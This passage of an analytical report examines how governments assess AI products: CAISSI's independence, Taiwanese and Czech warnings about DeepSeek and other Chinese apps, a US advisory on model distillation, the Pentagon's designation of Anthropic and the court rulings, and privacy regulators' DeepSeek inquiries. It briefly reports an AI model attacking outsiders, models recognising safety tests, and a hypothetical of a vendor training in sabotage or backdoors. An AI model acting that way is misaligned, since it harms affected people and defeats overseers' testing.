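The government can also consult the public on evaluation methods. On 4 August, while invited companies were reviewing the White House framework, NIST opened a draft framework for AI evaluation to public comment. The agency sought comments from people who use evaluation reports, including procurement specialists.

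### CAISSI's independence

The center that would do much of this work is small and has no permanent leader. The AP, in a report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. The center's director was hired in April and lost the job within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director, and so has limited time to defend an unwelcome finding.

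The AP's most serious claim is that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It came from two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center, and the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

Critics told the AP that the center might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but informal reporting makes alterations harder to detect because a phone call may leave no record that a journalist or court could request. Political influence could also affect what the center chooses to publish. The center's silence on new American models is consistent with such influence, but confidentiality terms in its agreements with American developers would explain it equally well.

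Others think being closer to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June give this view some support. The executive order assigned the classified benchmarks to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A center with better access to the President's staff might have kept that role. Such a center might also persuade officials to delay a dangerous release, which would be very valuable even if the public never heard about it.

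But that kind of influence doesn't help a hospital or a foreign government decide whether to trust a model. The center was also never far from politics, as the Commerce Secretary's 2025 statement about American dominance showed. AISI is also part of a government department, yet it published the finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models. Its place in government seems to matter less than whether it can publish without asking permission each time.

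NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns CAISSI to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, but doesn't require it to publish them. CAISSI is also the industry's main point of contact in the government, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies whose products it assesses. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the President's preferred term for AI, and NIST now uses it for commercial systems in general, so a CAISSI report that calls a product an "SI system" doesn't mean the product is smarter than people.

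In September Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. As of the AP's November story, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

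## Security agencies' warnings about Chinese AI products

The White House kept its rules for testing American models secret, while security agencies that warn about Chinese AI products publish their conclusions but often withhold some of the evidence. How much that matters depends on the kind of claim. In 2025 Taiwan's National Security Bureau tested five chatbot apps and mainly reported what the apps do. The same year, the Czech cyber agency NÚKIB based its warning about DeepSeek as much on what Chinese law could force the company to do as on what the product does. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, conduct that few outsiders can observe.

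### Taiwan's inspection of five apps

Focus Taiwan (2025) reported that the Bureau, Taiwan's top intelligence agency, announced its results on 16 November 2025. The Justice Ministry's Investigation Bureau and the police took part in the tests. The Taipei Times (2025) reported how many indicators each app violated.

| App | Company | Violations out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
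| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

The 15 indicators come from version 4.0 of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' security testing standard for mobile apps. They cover the collection of personal data, excessive permissions, data transmission and sharing, the extraction of system information, and biometric data. Using another body's existing standard is good practice because it makes it harder for an agency to pick indicators that suit the result it expects.

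Adding up the violations is less helpful. All five apps collected screenshots, which a tester can observe, and forced users to accept privacy terms that were unreasonable, which a tester has to judge. Each might count as one violation, although they differ greatly in how much harm they could do. The totals therefore don't show that Tongyi is more dangerous than DeepSeek.

The Taitung Branch of Taiwan's Forestry and Nature Conservation Agency reprinted the United Daily News' detailed account of the inspection in its security newsletter, *公務機密資訊安全維護* (2026). The account includes every score but no app versions, test dates or logs. It doesn't specify whether the testers used Android phones or iPhones, and it mentions only Chinese apps.

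The Ministry of Digital Affairs published much more detail when it tested four other Chinese apps in May 2026. Its *高德地圖等4款中製App資安檢測* (2026) lists each app's version and its result on each of 15 items, separately for Android and iPhone. The map app Amap failed 11 items on Android and 8 on iPhone. That difference is as large as the one between Tongyi and DeepSeek, so the Bureau's single score for each app could hide a substantial gap between its Android and iPhone versions.

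The ministry also tested only Chinese apps. The Bureau had done the same in an earlier round that included WeChat and Weibo, which the National Institute of Cyber Security's *中製 APP 資安風險高* describes. One of the ministry's 15 items was whether the app sends data to servers in China. All four apps did, and most American apps would presumably pass that item however much data they collected. Other items covered whether the app can use the microphone or read the phone's storage, which a chatbot from any country may need to do for voice chat or file uploads.

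The Bureau's scores show that the Chinese apps collect a lot of data, but without results for ChatGPT or Gemini on the same indicators, they don't show that the apps collect more than their competitors. The Bureau could fairly reply that its job is to warn about a hostile state, and that a microphone permission is more dangerous when that state can get the recordings. But that danger depends on who receives the data, which the scores don't measure.

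The Bureau also tested the apps' output, using ten categories from Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center. According to the reprinted account, the output included claims that China's central government currently governs Taiwan, and omitted terms such as "democracy" and "human rights". The account gives examples but not the number of questions or how often such answers appeared, so readers cannot compare the results with CAISI's scores for the same kind of bias. The Bureau also warned that the apps can produce inflammatory rumours and, in some circumstances, code for cyberattacks. Harmful output is not limited to Chinese products, since GAO's investigators got attack plans from four American chatbots.

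Taiwan's ban on these apps in government doesn't depend on the scores. The Ministry of Digital Affairs justified restricting DeepSeek because it is a Chinese product and might transfer data across borders. The government's rule covers Chinese brands in general, so an app with no violations would still be banned. A later Taipei Times (2025) report, published four days after the Bureau announced its results, could suggest that the inspection led to the ban because it mentions both in the same sentence.

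### What the Czech warning rests on

NÚKIB's eight-page *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek*, issued on 9 July 2025, covers the company's apps, website and API. Its numbered paragraphs make it fairly easy to separate the kinds of evidence.

| Basis | Examples | Stated source |
|---|---|---|
| Technical observation | iPhone app sends some device data unencrypted and has encryption keys written into its code; Android app is open to fake login screens | Internal analysis, unnamed partners, or none given |
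| Privacy terms | No stated limit on how long DeepSeek keeps data; December 2024 policy allowed it to record typing rhythm, February 2025 policy did not | DeepSeek's policies |
| Chinese law | Organisations must support intelligence work; technology makers must report security flaws to the state within two days | Named laws, some cited by article |
| Intelligence | Communist Party influences company appointments; Chinese state hackers attacked a Czech foreign ministry network | Unnamed partners; joint analysis by four Czech agencies |

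Outsiders could in principle repeat the technical work, but NÚKIB gave no app versions or test dates, and an update could fix any of these flaws. The flaws are a good reason to keep the app off an official's phone, because someone on the same public Wi-Fi might intercept its traffic. But they are poor evidence of state espionage, because the Chinese government doesn't need weak encryption in the app if it can get conversations from DeepSeek's servers.

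NÚKIB was vaguer about where the data goes. It wrote that "according to available information" the phone app's data also reaches servers belonging to Huawei and China Mobile. This claim goes further than the evidence behind the House committee's report, which was China Mobile code on DeepSeek's web login page, with no transfer observed. NÚKIB then cited evidence of sharing with ByteDance and added that its internal analysis confirmed "this information", but it did not specify whether that included the transfers to China Mobile. A list of the internet addresses that the app contacted would have made this clear.

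One claim about DeepSeek became stronger as others repeated it. NÚKIB wrote that, according to a partner, the app sends data to servers in Russia managed by a Chinese company, Zhejiang Taobao Network. bne IntelliNews' *Czech government bans DeepSeek in public administration* reports that Prime Minister Petr Fiala warned that DeepSeek's data is stored in Russia, not just sent there. The Record then attributed the claim about storage to "the Czech analysis" rather than to NÚKIB's unnamed partner.

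Some of the warning's other evidence is weak. NÚKIB treated DeepSeek's founder attending a symposium with China's premier as a sign of deeper ties to the government, but a government might invite the head of any prominent technology company. It also counted ten countries and territories that had acted against DeepSeek, and inferred that they were responding to an objective evaluation of the risk. Taiwan was one of the ten, and four months later Taiwan's Bureau cited other countries' warnings and bans in support of its own. If the agencies rely on each other or on the same few app analyses, the ten measures may be much weaker evidence than ten independent assessments would be.

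### The legal effect

The warning requires Czech operators of critical infrastructure, essential services and important information systems to rate the threat as "High", meaning likely to very likely, in their risk assessments, but it doesn't ban the products. Operators must also take the resulting security requirements into account when choosing suppliers, and NÚKIB noted that doing so to the extent the law requires doesn't unlawfully restrict competition. For the general public, NÚKIB only recommended paying attention to what the products collect.

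The Czech government approved a separate resolution on DeepSeek the same day, according to NÚKIB (2025), and that resolution kept the products out of public administration. Other organisations chose to set stricter rules than the warning did. Charles University's *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products* cites the warning as the basis for a ban on work use, which extends to private devices connected to the university's network.

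NÚKIB exempted DeepSeek's open-source models if an organisation runs them locally without connecting to the company's servers, and the university kept that exemption. Taiwan's government ban includes local downloads. The Czech position makes sense if the main danger is data reaching China, but Taiwan's makes more sense if the danger includes propaganda, because censorship trained into a model remains when someone else hosts it.

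The wording of the Czech exemption is a little odd because it describes models whose "entire source code" is open to analysis. DeepSeek publishes model weights, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. An organisation could disconnect the model and be confident that no data leaves, but it would be less confident about everything the model has learned to do.

### What a government could compel

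NÚKIB's most serious judgement is that China is "highly likely" to use DeepSeek's products for intelligence work. It presented this judgement before any of the app analysis and based it on past espionage, Chinese law and the state's influence over companies, so the argument does not depend on how secure the app is.

A laboratory test can show that an app sends a phone's location to a server in China, but not what happens to the data there. If officials order DeepSeek to hand over a user's conversations, the copying takes place on the server and the app's behavior does not change. Finding no sign of a handover in a laboratory test therefore reveals almost nothing about whether one occurred. Requiring such a test as proof would mean rejecting a claim that data was handed over even if it were true.

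Readers can judge from documents whether the Chinese government could get DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek says in its own policy that it stores data in China. According to NÚKIB, Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation to support intelligence activities and keep what it learns about them confidential. These two facts make it reasonable to believe that the government could get the data, and a ministry doesn't have to wait for proof of misuse before choosing another supplier.

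NÚKIB's warning doesn't show that the Chinese government has ordered a company to hand over foreign users' data, or how likely it is to. NÚKIB's main evidence of intent is a hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry since 2022 by APT31, a group it links to China's Ministry of State Security. The campaign shows that China is willing to spy on the Czech Republic. But the hackers attacked the ministry's network directly, so cases in which Beijing had ordered a company to hand over such data would be more relevant, and NÚKIB gave none. The warning supports the claim that the government "could" do this much better than the claim that it is "highly likely" to.

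The legal argument, too, applies to any company in China that holds foreigners' data there, not just DeepSeek. NÚKIB accepted this implication two months later, in September, when it issued a broader warning about products that transfer data to China or allow remote administration from there. NÚKIB (2025) explained that this warning was also not a direct ban.

One objection is that other governments can compel companies too. For example, Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government require American providers to help it collect foreigners' communications. NÚKIB's best answer is that China has attacked Czech networks and that Chinese authorities can define espionage broadly without independent judicial review. This reasonably justifies treating China and the United States differently, but it depends partly on the Czech Republic's relations with each. A country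 with different allies could accept every fact in the warning and still rate the threat lower.

To judge a claim about compulsion, readers need to know which legal provision applies, whether it covers data about foreigners, what data the company holds, whether a court could block an order, and how likely the agency thinks an order is. NÚKIB covered the laws and the data well, but it didn't discuss whether Article 7 has limits, and it cited no legal opinion that a sceptical reader could consult.

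### The US accusation of distillation

On 8 September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024. Unlike NÚKIB's central judgement, this accusation concerns what companies have already done, so logs and account records could prove it.

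The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* called the advisory detailed enough to list which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests. For example, the agencies described a grey market of "transfer stations" that forward requests to American services and hide their origin. But the entry on DeepSeek, which names 12 American models and nine kinds of capability, includes no log extracts, account records or request counts as evidence. Its only footnote cites DeepSeek's own technical report for the cost of training.

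The dates are among the few details in that entry that outsiders can check, and they don't match the models' release dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used the 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original V3 and R1 by January 2025, before most of the listed models were available. The agencies may have meant later updates with similar names, such as R1-0528, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after mid-2025. A mistake like this makes the entry's unsupported details harder to trust, though the accusation could still be true.

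The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which Moonshot could use without bypassing any access restrictions. Listing it beside closed models such as Claude Fable 5 mixes ordinary use of a free model with what the agencies call malicious extraction.

The agencies also asserted that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, inferring this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale alone can't establish this claim. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. The agencies may still be right, because a small amount of well-chosen data can greatly improve a model's reasoning, but they would need evidence of how much the distilled data improved the models.

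The agencies' statement that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaign is also weaker than it sounds. Officials could have known of the campaign without ordering or paying for it. American companies had made the accusation publicly by February 2026, so after that officials could have learned of it from the news. The claim would be much more serious if they knew in 2024, but the agencies didn't give a date.

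Chinese officials' public replies were to earlier versions of the accusation. In April, a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* also quotes the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Neither reply addresses any specific claim. None of the six companies appears to have published a detailed answer to the advisory, although DeepSeek could easily have pointed out the problem with the dates.

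The advisory is easier to defend as advice to its main audience, American AI companies, which can check their own logs for the patterns the agencies describe and ignore the warning if they find none. But the agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so a company that misidentified an honest customer could give that customer worse answers without the customer knowing.

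### Judging evidence that stays secret

Agencies often can't reveal how they know something without losing the source, but readers can still check how much of a warning is supported by public evidence. NÚKIB wrote that it had used classified information from domestic and foreign partners. The public evidence includes Chinese law, DeepSeek's storage of data in China and the public attribution of the APT31 attacks. It supports caution with DeepSeek's app and API, but none of it supports the claim about Russian servers.

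Much less of the US accusation would remain, and most of what remained would come from the companies that say they are the victims. Just Security summarises their statements from February 2026, including Anthropic's count of over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Where the advisory names the Chinese companies, it doesn't distinguish between American developers' information and the agencies' own intelligence. If the agencies mostly relied on the developers' logs, their advisory adds little independent support. Intercepted messages from inside DeepSeek would be much stronger evidence and might also reveal what the Chinese government knew.

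The agencies could have told readers which of these it was without exposing a source. A sentence saying that they had confirmed the DeepSeek campaign with evidence that didn't come from an AI company, and how confident they were, would have been more useful to outside readers than the list of 12 models. NÚKIB came closer by marking several findings as its own analysis or a partner's, though it didn't specify which ones relied on classified information.

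## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, 2026

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. Anthropic sued in two courts, so the Pentagon had to defend its evidence before a judge, which the agencies that warned about DeepSeek have not had to do. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion that the Pentagon had made under a different law.

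### What the designation means

A supply chain risk designation lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases without following the usual procedure for barring a contractor. The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes.

Congress wrote the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it worried that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The law defines the risk as the chance that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the Secretary must determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which measures he considered. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

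The second statute, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of a 2018 procurement security law. It normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond, but the Pentagon used an exception for urgent national security cases. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under this statute must be filed within 60 days of the notice and go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. There were two cases because of this separate route.

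Section 3252 covers only purchases for national security systems. It doesn't let the Secretary stop other agencies from using a product, or stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with its maker. In court, the Justice Department read the designation narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department's lawyers said a contractor could still use Claude for other customers and even to write software for a Pentagon system under a general license.

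The designation did damage beyond its legal scope. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and the company estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### From contract dispute to designation

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

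On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential to national security and compel it to comply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon, a Friday, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate the company, and that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The memorandum assessing the risk is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday, 3 March. On Wednesday, the memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, told Amodei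 in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued on 9 March but, according to its appeal brief to the D.C. Circuit, did not receive the determination itself until 19 March (Anthropic 2026). On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 law.

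### What the record contained

The government had to give Lin the administrative record, the material behind its decision. Michael's four-page memorandum contained all of the reasoning for the decision. Michael had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so the official who assessed the company's trustworthiness was a party to the dispute.

| Claim in the memorandum | What the court found |
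|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation | The record described no means of doing so, and Anthropic's evidence that it cannot reach a deployed model went unrebutted |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model doesn't change; Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department tests and approves |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department tests each model before use, and the record didn't explain why those tests would miss them |
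| Anthropic demanded an approval role in operations | Michael later traced this to an offer to consider exceptions to the two restrictions by phone |
| Anthropic questioned the use of Claude in an operation | An unnamed executive had commented to a vendor; Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection |

The record contained no technical assessment of Claude. It did include a vendor's "due diligence" report, dated two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, but Lin found no evidence of the alleged risks in it. The department had tested Claude before deploying it, but Michael used none of those results. He told the court that the department was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

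The government's reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from future updates. The government later told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern", although the memorandum had treated it as the main one.

Lin based her technical account on declarations by two Anthropic executives, which she accepted because the government offered nothing to contradict them. Accepting uncontradicted evidence is a sound way to decide a lawsuit, but the declarations are weaker evidence about the product than an independent examination would be.

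### Procedure, evidence and the Constitution

The two procedural faults are the easiest to correct, because the department could in principle redo both steps properly. Hegseth asserted that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed any. The risk assessment came from Michael's research and engineering office instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

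Lin's findings on the evidence are harder to dispute. She held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier. She found no articulable reason in the record to expect sabotage. She also found that the decision was arbitrary and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext, because the explanations had shifted and the analysis came one business day after the conclusion. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on commercial activity.

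Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. More technical documentation would not have fixed this, because the memorandum itself cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. She also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving Anthropic notice or a chance to respond. The memorandum rested on a basic misunderstanding of how deployed models work, which the company could have corrected in a letter if it had been given notice.

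Anthropic lost its claim that the President had violated the separation of powers, and some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier. The test under administrative law was whether the record permitted the decision, so Judge Lin did not rule on whether Claude is safe for military use.

### The case for the Pentagon

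An AI model is unusually hard for a buyer to inspect, and Anthropic deliberately trains values into each new version of Claude. The company had said publicly that some lawful military uses conflicted with its values. If Anthropic trained a future model to perform badly at those uses, the department might discover this only during an operation, and people could die if it waited for proof of sabotage.

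At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer also suggested that the restrictions might grow, speaking of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. The government also argued that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from other contractors' products.

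Judges are also poorly placed to predict threats. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin accepted that the government was owed deference, but found too little to defer to. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The difference was that the department distrusted Anthropic, mainly because of the company's questions and public criticism. The department also decides when to install a new version, so it could decline one. Ordinary procurement rules already appear to address the problem with subcontractors, which the memorandum never raised. Lin added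 that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage, since they threatened to compel Anthropic's services, kept negotiating and later discussed working with its Mythos model.

This is a convincing answer to the case the department made, but it is somewhat less convincing about the underlying risk. Lin relied on the department's tests, which prompt a model with realistic scenarios, and AISI found that several Claude models could recognize AISI's own tests. The department could have presented evidence of this kind, along with a reason to think Anthropic more likely than its competitors to exploit this gap in testing, but it presented neither.

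### The appeals court's answer

The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk covered by the 2018 law, and described reasons that came largely from an under secretary's memorandum.

The judges' questions in May suggest why the majority disagreed with Lin. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, asked whether an unpredictable model was still a concern even leaving aside the supposed kill switch. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined it, called Claude "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

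Much of the disagreement between the two courts seems to be about how much evidence a Secretary needs, although they applied different statutes and the D.C. Circuit also had a later Pentagon decision on reconsideration before it. Anthropic argues that the majority's rule gives a Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If the majority is right, an exclusion can be lawful even when the assessment behind it is very thin.

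The position in early December 2026 was:

- **Section 3252 designation and the February orders:** Lin ruled them unlawful, found a permanent injunction appropriate and refused the government a seven-day stay. The government's appeal of her March injunction had been on hold pending the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) expected the government to fight the August ruling too, but public reports don't settle whether it has appealed.
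- **Exclusion under the 2018 law:** This stands. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would agree. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the panel had delayed its decision's effect, but delaying a decision that rejects a challenge doesn't lift the exclusion.

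Anyone who quotes only "illegal and baseless" or only "ample support" is therefore describing half of the outcome.

### What a court can and cannot check

Before the lawsuits, the public had little more than social media posts to explain the designation. The litigation produced the memorandum, sworn declarations and months of emails. The government filed the entire administrative record in Lin's case on the public docket, whereas an agency that publishes voluntarily can leave out embarrassing emails. At a hearing in July, Lin said the record had "gotten worse for the government" after the emails came out, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

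A court can also make officials commit to a position. In March, Michael complained on X of "dozens of factual errors" in Lin's first ruling, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported. By August, the government had not disputed most of the important facts.

Court review is slow, however. Lin's final ruling came 181 days after Hegseth's post and five days before the end of the department's 180-day period for removing Claude from its systems. Her preliminary injunction, issued 17 days after Anthropic sued, prevented much of the harm in the meantime. No court has suspended the exclusion under the 2018 law.

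Court review also requires a plaintiff with a legal injury and enough money to sue. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake, but a small supplier might accept an unfair exclusion because a lawsuit would cost more than the contract. Foreign companies can sometimes sue, too. In August the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon should have notified the Chinese company Hesai and shown it the unclassified evidence before labeling it a Chinese military company, though the court left the label in place. In a case brought by the drone maker DJI, another panel of the court partly reversed a ruling for the government (Garcia, 2026). But harm to a company's reputation usually doesn't support a due process claim unless the company also loses some legal right. The US advisory on distillation accused six companies without barring them from anything, so courts may never review it.

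## Data protection regulators' examinations of chatbots

A data protection authority normally questions the company and states which legal duty it thinks the company broke, and courts can overturn its decision. Authorities in Italy, South Korea and Canada have examined ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok in this way. Anthropic, by contrast, had to sue before it saw the Pentagon's reasoning. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority took a different approach and tested four chatbots as voting advisers.

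Most of these cases ended in a compliance finding, which applies a legal rule to facts. A company that sent personal data abroad without telling its users may have broken the law whether it did so once or a million times. The Dutch authority produced a measurement, which shows how much or how often something happens and requires a sample and a scoring rule. Even a correct compliance finding may give a buyer little information about how a product usually behaves.

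### South Korea's examination of DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the country's privacy regulator, wrote to the company's headquarters in China. The PIPC asked who was responsible for personal data, what the service collected and why, how the company stored the data, and whether it shared them.

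The PIPC also began its own analysis without waiting for a reply. According to The Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*, it worked with specialist institutions to set up a realistic environment for using DeepSeek and analyze the traffic. By mid-February it had found that DeepSeek was sending data to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. *How South Korea uncovered DeepSeek’s hidden data pipeline to ByteDance* (Lee, 2025) attributes the discovery to technical analysis of proxy servers, which relay traffic between a user and other servers. The PIPC recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service, and on 15 February the company stopped new downloads, though existing users kept access.

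The PIPC announced its full results on 24 April. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States, without asking users or mentioning it in the privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies, the ByteDance-affiliated cloud provider Volcano, received users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps.

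Traffic analysis alone probably couldn't have established all of this, since it doesn't show what DeepSeek's servers send to others. The PIPC learned more because DeepSeek gave it documents on its overseas transfers, as Nam Seok, the head of the investigation, said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). DeepSeek admitted the transfers to Volcano and said it used Volcano's cloud to improve security and the user interface. The PIPC replied that neither purpose required the text of the prompts.

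The PIPC therefore had a technical observation and an admission, which is better evidence of where DeepSeek's data goes than security agencies have published. Nam also compared DeepSeek with other chatbots, which Taiwan's inspectors did not do. He said ChatGPT and similar services send data abroad too, but DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission.

DeepSeek changed most of what the PIPC criticized while the examination was still under way.

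| Problem | DeepSeek's response |
|---|---|
| Prompt text went to Volcano | Admitted it and blocked further transfers from 10 April |
| Users couldn't refuse the use of their prompts for training | Added an opt-out on 17 March |
| Privacy policy was only in Chinese and English and lacked required details | Submitted a revised policy on 28 March |
| Policy claimed the right to record typing patterns | Said it had never collected them and removed the clause |
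| No age check, although the company said it collected no data from children under 14 | Added age verification |

DeepSeek's answer about typing patterns is the weakest item in the table. The company said it had written the clause before deciding what to collect. This is plausible, but press accounts of the PIPC's briefing mention only the company's assurance, not a test that confirmed it.

The number of people affected is also doubtful. The PIPC estimated that DeepSeek might have improperly transferred the information of around 1.5 million users, based on about 50,000 daily users over one month. Since 50,000 times 30 is 1.5 million, the estimate may count someone who used the app every day as 30 people. Lee put the number of South Korean users at 1.2 million in February, so the estimate could still be roughly right. However, it covers only the month before the suspension. Existing users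 could still enter prompts after that, and DeepSeek didn't block the transfers until April.

The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data* explains that the PIPC issues "correction recommendations" for clear violations and "improvement recommendations" where a violation is uncertain but the company should do better. The correction recommendations told DeepSeek to establish a legal basis for overseas transfers, destroy the prompts it had sent to Volcano and publish its policy in Korean. The improvement recommendations covered matters such as children's data and general security. Other assessors could easily copy this distinction, which lets readers tell which findings the PIPC was confident about.

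A company can refuse a correction recommendation, but if it accepts within ten days, the recommendation has the force of an official order. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done, and the PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks. DeepSeek resumed downloads on 28 April. Accounts differ on how much it had agreed to. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reported a formal notice of acceptance, while The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* said it had "partially accepted" the recommendations.

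The PIPC disclosed its conclusions more fully than its technical work. Press accounts of the April briefing name only one of the four recipients and include no app version, server addresses or traffic records. An outsider would struggle to repeat the analysis from these accounts. DeepSeek had also blocked the transfers two weeks before the briefing, so a new test would find nothing even if the original finding was correct. Once a company has fixed a fault, the regulator's records may be the only remaining evidence of it, which is a good reason to publish at least the parts that don't expose users.

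### Italy's ban on DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, reached a decision on DeepSeek in two days. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that on 28 January 2025 the Garante asked what data DeepSeek collected, from what sources, for what purpose, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU data protection law did not apply to it.

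The Garante confirmed that the app was gone from the stores but found that the website still worked and existing users could still log in. On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation. Its other findings came largely from the company's privacy policy, which was available only in English and did not give a specific legal basis for each use of data.

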